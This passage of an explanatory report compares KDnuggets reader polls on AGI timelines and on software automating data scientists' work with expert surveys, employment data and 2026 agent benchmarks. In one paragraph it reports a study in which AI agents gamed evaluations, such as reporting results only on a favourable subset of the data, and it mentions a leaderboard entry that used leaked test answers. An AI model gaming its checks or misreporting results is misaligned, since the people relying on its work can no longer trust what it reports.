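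### A vote compared with a 50% probability

These two kinds of question can produce different answers from the same person. A reader might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving within 10 years, 15% in 11–20 years, 20% in 21–50 years, 10% in 51–100 years, 5% later and 20% never. If she votes for the most likely bin, she chooses "in 10 years or less". But her probabilities add up to only 45% after 20 years, so the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving is about 28 years away, in the third bin.

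Sceptics can differ in the same way. Someone who puts 40% on "never" and spreads the other 60% across the dated bins, with at most 15% in each, may well vote "never" in a poll but could still think AGI more likely than not within 100 years. This may partly explain why 12% of KDnuggets voters chose "never", compared with only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents when asked for a 50% date. When asked for a 90% date, 16.5% of their respondents chose "never".

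Nobody knows how KDnuggets voters chose their dates. The research group AI Impacts wrote in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) that it was unclear how people interpret a request for a date without a probability, but that they may mean the date by which they think AGI is 50% likely. Some voters may also have given the later date by which they felt fairly sure of AGI. Because voters gave no probabilities, the 67% who chose a date within 50 years do not amount to a 67% chance of AGI in that time. If every voter had thought AGI was 55% likely within 50 years and had chosen a date in that period on that basis, the poll would have shown 100% of votes within 50 years.

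Even questions about probability can give inconsistent results. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the survey by Grace and colleagues in more detail. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median of 40, but others asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. When the question was about automating all occupations, and followed a series about particular ones, the 50% date moved out to 90 years. These differences are larger than the gap between KDnuggets voters and the experts, so that gap deserves only moderate confidence.

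In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander suspected that many researchers had never thought the question through and gave whatever number sounded reasonable. He cited "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to be about 30 years away. The KDnuggets median of 29 years is close to that figure, but it was interpolated from binned answers. Fewer than a quarter of the voters chose the bin that contains it, and more than two fifths chose an earlier one.

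The optimism of Asian voters has better support from the researcher surveys. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, compared with 74 years for North Americans. The median was 28 years for respondents from China and 76 for those from the United States. The researchers had answered an invitation, and their regional mix was close to that of a sample of nonrespondents, so the gap is unlikely to come from unusually enthusiastic Asians volunteering. Grace and colleagues classified respondents by where they had been undergraduates, and many of those from Asia were studying or working outside it.

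The regional gap was much smaller for some specific jobs. Asians and North Americans both expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 to 11 years. Asians expected the same for surgeons in 31 years, and North Americans in 41. The two groups disagreed most about the broadest milestones, the kind KDnuggets had asked about.

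## The polls on automating data science, and how the forecasts stand in 2026

KDnuggets also asked its readers about their own job. In 2015 it asked when software would take over most of the "expert-level" tasks that data scientists were then doing, and it repeated the question in February and March 2020. The median dates in both polls fall in the 2020s, so there is already evidence to check them against.

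### The automation polls of 2015 and 2020

KDnuggets' *Data Scientists Automated and Unemployed by 2025?* (2015) reported 255 voters, although the printed counts add up to 256. *When Will AutoML replace Data Scientists?* (2020), also from KDnuggets, reported 636. The 2020 poll also asked voters how many projects they had done with AutoML, which is software that automates choosing, building and tuning machine-learning models. KDnuggets showed the overall 2020 result only as a chart, so the "2020, all" column below is an average of the two groups to its right, weighted by their sizes (52% had done no AutoML projects and 48% had done at least one).

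| Answer | 2015 (votes) | 2020, all | 2020, no AutoML projects | 2020, one or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now (already happened in 2015 wording) | 5.1% (13) | 8.8% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| In 1–2 years | 3.9% (10) | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| In 2–5 years | 14% (35) | 20.0% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| In 5–10 years | 28% (72) | 25.0% | 27.0% | 22.8% |
| In 10–20 years | 16% (42) | 13.6% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
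| In 20–50 years | 7.8% (20) | 6.3% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| More than 50 years | 6.3% (16) | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Never | 18.8% (48) | 17.6% | 16.2% | 19.1% |

In 2015, 51% of voters expected automation within 10 years, and in 2020, 58% did. The 2020 write-up opened with the question "Will AI always be 5-10 years away?" The interpolated median for 2015 is 5 + 5 × (128 − 58)/72, or about 9.9 years, which puts automation at about 2025. The same method gives 8.4 years for 2020, in line with KDnuggets' own estimate of 8–9. That puts automation at 2028–29, three or four years later than the 2015 poll implied.

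The expected wait got a little shorter, but the rise from 51% to 58% is about as large as the margin of error for a difference between two random samples of these sizes. In 2015, 23% of voters thought that automation had already happened or would happen within five years. Five years later, only about 9% thought it had happened.

As in the AGI poll, Asian voters were the most optimistic. In 2015, 60% of them expected automation within 10 years, though only about 40 voted. In 2020, the figure was 73%, compared with 57% in Europe and 53% in the US and Canada, and only 9% of Asian voters said "never".

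### The dispute over "expert level"

Several readers objected in 2015 that nobody had defined "expert-level". Brian Stamper suggested letting the poll define it, so that if "5–10 years" won, expert-level work would mean whatever software could do in 5–10 years. Katharina Morik argued that the expert level is whatever lies just above the subtasks that software already handles, so it keeps rising until it covers "all science and philosophy". If voters thought of it that way, automation could stay 5–10 years away forever, however fast the software improved. Thomas Dinsmore thought that software already did some of the tasks and would never do others.

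Piatetsky-Shapiro answered that expert-level analysis should mean "what is done now by PhD-level Data Scientists", and added that some of them had no PhD. He thought the poll result still stood. His definition is useful because it fixes the target at the practice of 2015, much as Gabor Melli had wanted a fixed target for his KDD Cup test, but he offered it after people had voted. The 2020 poll asked about tasks "currently" done by people, which meant the work of 2020. If software had taken over some routine work since 2015, the later voters were judging a harder set of tasks, which would explain part of the delay.

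### Experience and optimism

AutoML users and non-users gave similar forecasts, with interpolated medians of 8.0 and 8.6 years. Users were somewhat more likely to say that software had already reached expert level, and also somewhat more likely to say it never would. Among people with two or more AutoML projects, 12.2% said "now" and 20.4% said "never". The gap between users and non-users on "never" is about 3 points, and random samples of this size could easily differ by twice that.

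KDnuggets made the gap on "never" look even smaller in its text. It wrote that 17.6% of people without AutoML experience said "never" and 49% expected a wait of five years or more, but those figures match the results for all respondents, including AutoML users. In the full data in the same write-up, the figures for non-users were 16.2% and 53.4%.

An earlier poll, from July 2017, found a larger effect of experience, but it asked a different question: whether increased automation and AI would make society better or worse. In KDnuggets' *Optimism about AI improving society is high, but drops with experience*, 59% of 588 voters said better and 14% said worse. More than 60% of people who had developed AI or machine-learning systems for less than four years, or not at all, were optimistic, but optimism fell sharply among those with more experience.

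The write-up raised the question of whether people should pay more attention to the experts, and compared them with the scientists who warned about climate change in the 1970s. That comparison is weak because those scientists were warning about the subject they studied, while building predictive models doesn't make someone an expert on society. The result also doesn't show when experienced readers expected human-level AI, because people can dread it or look forward to it whether they expect it soon or late.

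The number of beginners among the voters matters. In a late 2017 poll on demand for data scientists, about 60% of nearly 1,200 voters had two years' experience or less. The AGI poll followed soon after and drew a similar number of votes, so beginners probably made up a large share of its voters too.

### Demand for data scientists

The demand poll asked when demand for data scientists and machine-learning experts would begin to decline. According to KDnuggets' *When Will Demand for Data Scientists/Machine Learning Experts Peak?*, the most common answer was 4–6 years and the median was 8–9 years. The most experienced voters were the least worried about their jobs. Over 35% of those with more than 16 years' experience expected no decline for at least 25 years, compared with just under 20% of voters in each region.

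Piatetsky-Shapiro thought demand for data scientists felt like a bubble, and that it could reasonably peak in four to nine years, between late 2021 and late 2026. He didn't expect data scientists to become unemployed, but thought the job would become an ordinary one with stable salaries, as web development had.

Readers were more confident in 2021, when a blog post predicting the extinction of data scientists prompted another poll. It drew over 3,800 votes, 55% of them from Asia. KDnuggets' *Relax! Data Scientists will not go extinct in 10 years* reported that about 70% expected demand to be higher in ten years, including 50% who expected a significant increase. Only 6.6% expected a significant decrease. Over 90% thought the role would change, and 54% thought it would change a lot. Asian voters were the most likely to expect a big rise in demand, and in the 2020 poll they had expected automation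 soonest. These views are compatible because cheaper analysis can lead companies to want more of it.

So far the 2021 majority has been right, at least in the United States. The country had 168,900 data scientists in 2022 (O*NET OnLine, *National Employment Trends*) and 245,900 in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Data Scientists*). The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts growth of 34.6% from 2025 to 2035. *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (FOX 10 Phoenix, 2026) gives the same increase as 95,400 jobs, which implies about 276,000 data scientists in 2025. The early part of Piatetsky-Shapiro's range was therefore wrong for the US, but these figures don't rule out a peak in 2026.

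The projection is weak evidence about the effects of AI because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. The Bureau warns that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

### AI agents and data-science work

The best evidence of whether software can do data scientists' work comes from tests of AI agents, not from employment growth. These agents are language models that write and run code, look at the results and try again. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests them on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model. An agent passes a competition if its score would have earned a medal. This is close to the test Melli proposed in 2002, though a medal is easier to get than a win.

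In October 2024, the best agent won medals in 17% of the competitions, and nobody had posted a better result by the start of 2025. So the 2015 voters' median date was too early. By February 2026 the figure was 61%, with about 80% on the easiest competitions and about 40% on the hardest. One entry reached 78%, but the leaderboard marks it for using leaked test answers.

The 2020 headline was about when AutoML would replace data scientists, but conventional AutoML accounts for only part of this progress. *AgentGA* (2026) reports the average share of human competitors that each system beat across 16 Kaggle competitions. The agent beat 71%, and AutoGluon, a newer AutoML package than most of the 2020 voters had named, beat 58%. H2O AutoML, the tool those voters mentioned most often, beat 35%.

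Competitions leave out much of a data scientist's job, because someone else has already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, set 17 business problems that needed knowledge of an industry, such as insurance or food production. Over ten days in October 2025, 29 human teams competed and could use any AI tools. Three agents working alone were tested later and would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th. They easily beat the median team, but that team's score was very low, and teams got zero for any problem they skipped. However, the agents had only 10 minutes per problem. The best teams used AI for the coding and made the main decisions themselves.

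A test with models from early 2026 came closer to Piatetsky-Shapiro's standard of PhD-level work. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks and 12 hours to improve them. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, and the best of the four agents improved results by 10.4% on average. Most of the gains came from routine engineering, such as tuning settings or making a model larger, and few came from ideas about the scientific problem. But routine tuning is a large part of expert data science, so this counts as automating some of it.

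People still had to design a trustworthy evaluation, which is itself expert-level data science. In a pilot on 12 tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that agents had gamed the evaluation on five, for example by reporting results only for a favourable part of the data. Human reviewers then reproduced each published result, fixed how the data was split and kept the test data away from the agents. After that, the auditors found no cheating.

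Agents also have trouble deciding which data to use. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), 61% to 72% of wrong values, depending on how the agent behaved, came from choosing the wrong data or drawing the wrong conclusion from documents or the web. Calculation errors accounted for only 8–12%. In *DSAgentBench*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out 275 data-science tasks on an ordinary computer, using its programs through the screen. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7%. Some of the failures came from trouble operating the computer, which newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a separate test of computer use, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, and took about half as long per task.

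GPT-6 Astra may have taken the automation of data science further. After early access to the model, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, called it a fully capable AI engineer that could help choose and train models, label data and read logs. This was the opinion of enthusiastic users, not the result of a controlled test, but those tasks were much of what KDnuggets readers did for a living.

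By December 2026, agents could build and tune many models at or near expert level, but people were still often needed to frame the problem, pick the data and check the evaluation. Whether agents could do "most" expert-level tasks depends on how one counts the tasks. The 2020 poll's median of 2028–29 looks reasonable, though the work that PhD-level data scientists were doing in 2015 may be automated sooner.

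### AGI forecasts since the 2018 poll

AI researchers' forecasts have moved closer to those of the KDnuggets voters. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the researchers' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, a roundup updated in November 2026, reports two later surveys in the same series. The date was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the October 2023 survey, in which AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers. The interpolated median of the KDnuggets AGI poll was also about 2047. The match is partly luck, because the questions and milestones differed, but the KDnuggets voters no longer look unusually optimistic compared with the researchers.

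A more recent panel gives later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about AGI. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, while superforecasters expected it in 2047.

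Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the fairest comparison is with the KDnuggets median without "never" votes, which was 2040. The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so their overall 50% date is the year by which they would be 62.5% confident if arrival before 2100 were certain (80% × 62.5% = 50%). A rough estimate is 2057, halfway between their 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. That is ten years after the KDnuggets median with "never" votes included, but the real gap may be smaller because a panel could take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

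There is also some reason to think the panel was too cautious. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

Other forecasters expect AGI sooner. Dilmegani reports that Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2041, and that users of the forecasting site Metaculus give the same chance by 2033. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected it in 2028 or 2029, though AI companies benefit from excitement about AI. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts by different kinds of experts and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years,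 but judged none of the forecasts especially reliable.

### What AI can do under the 2018 definition

ARC-AGI-3 is no longer a clear counterexample to the claim that AI can do any intellectual task a human being can. It is a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions. Every leading model scored below 1% when it launched in March 2026, but Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%. According to R&D World, in a run with OpenAI software that managed the model's context, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed.

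AI agents are still weak at long research projects. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, in which an agent has to review the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. The best of the 26 combinations of model and settings passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. The main problems were a lack of rigour and limited expert intuition; gaps in the agents' knowledge of physics mattered much less.

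Most people couldn't do any of those physics tasks, so failing them doesn't show that AI is behind an average person. But KDnuggets didn't say whether "a human being" includes the best expert in each subject. If it does, AGI had not arrived by December 2026. The 22.5% of voters who chose "in 10 years or less" had until about the start of 2028. That left roughly a year, which is very little time to close every remaining gap, but the leading models went from almost zero to near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months.
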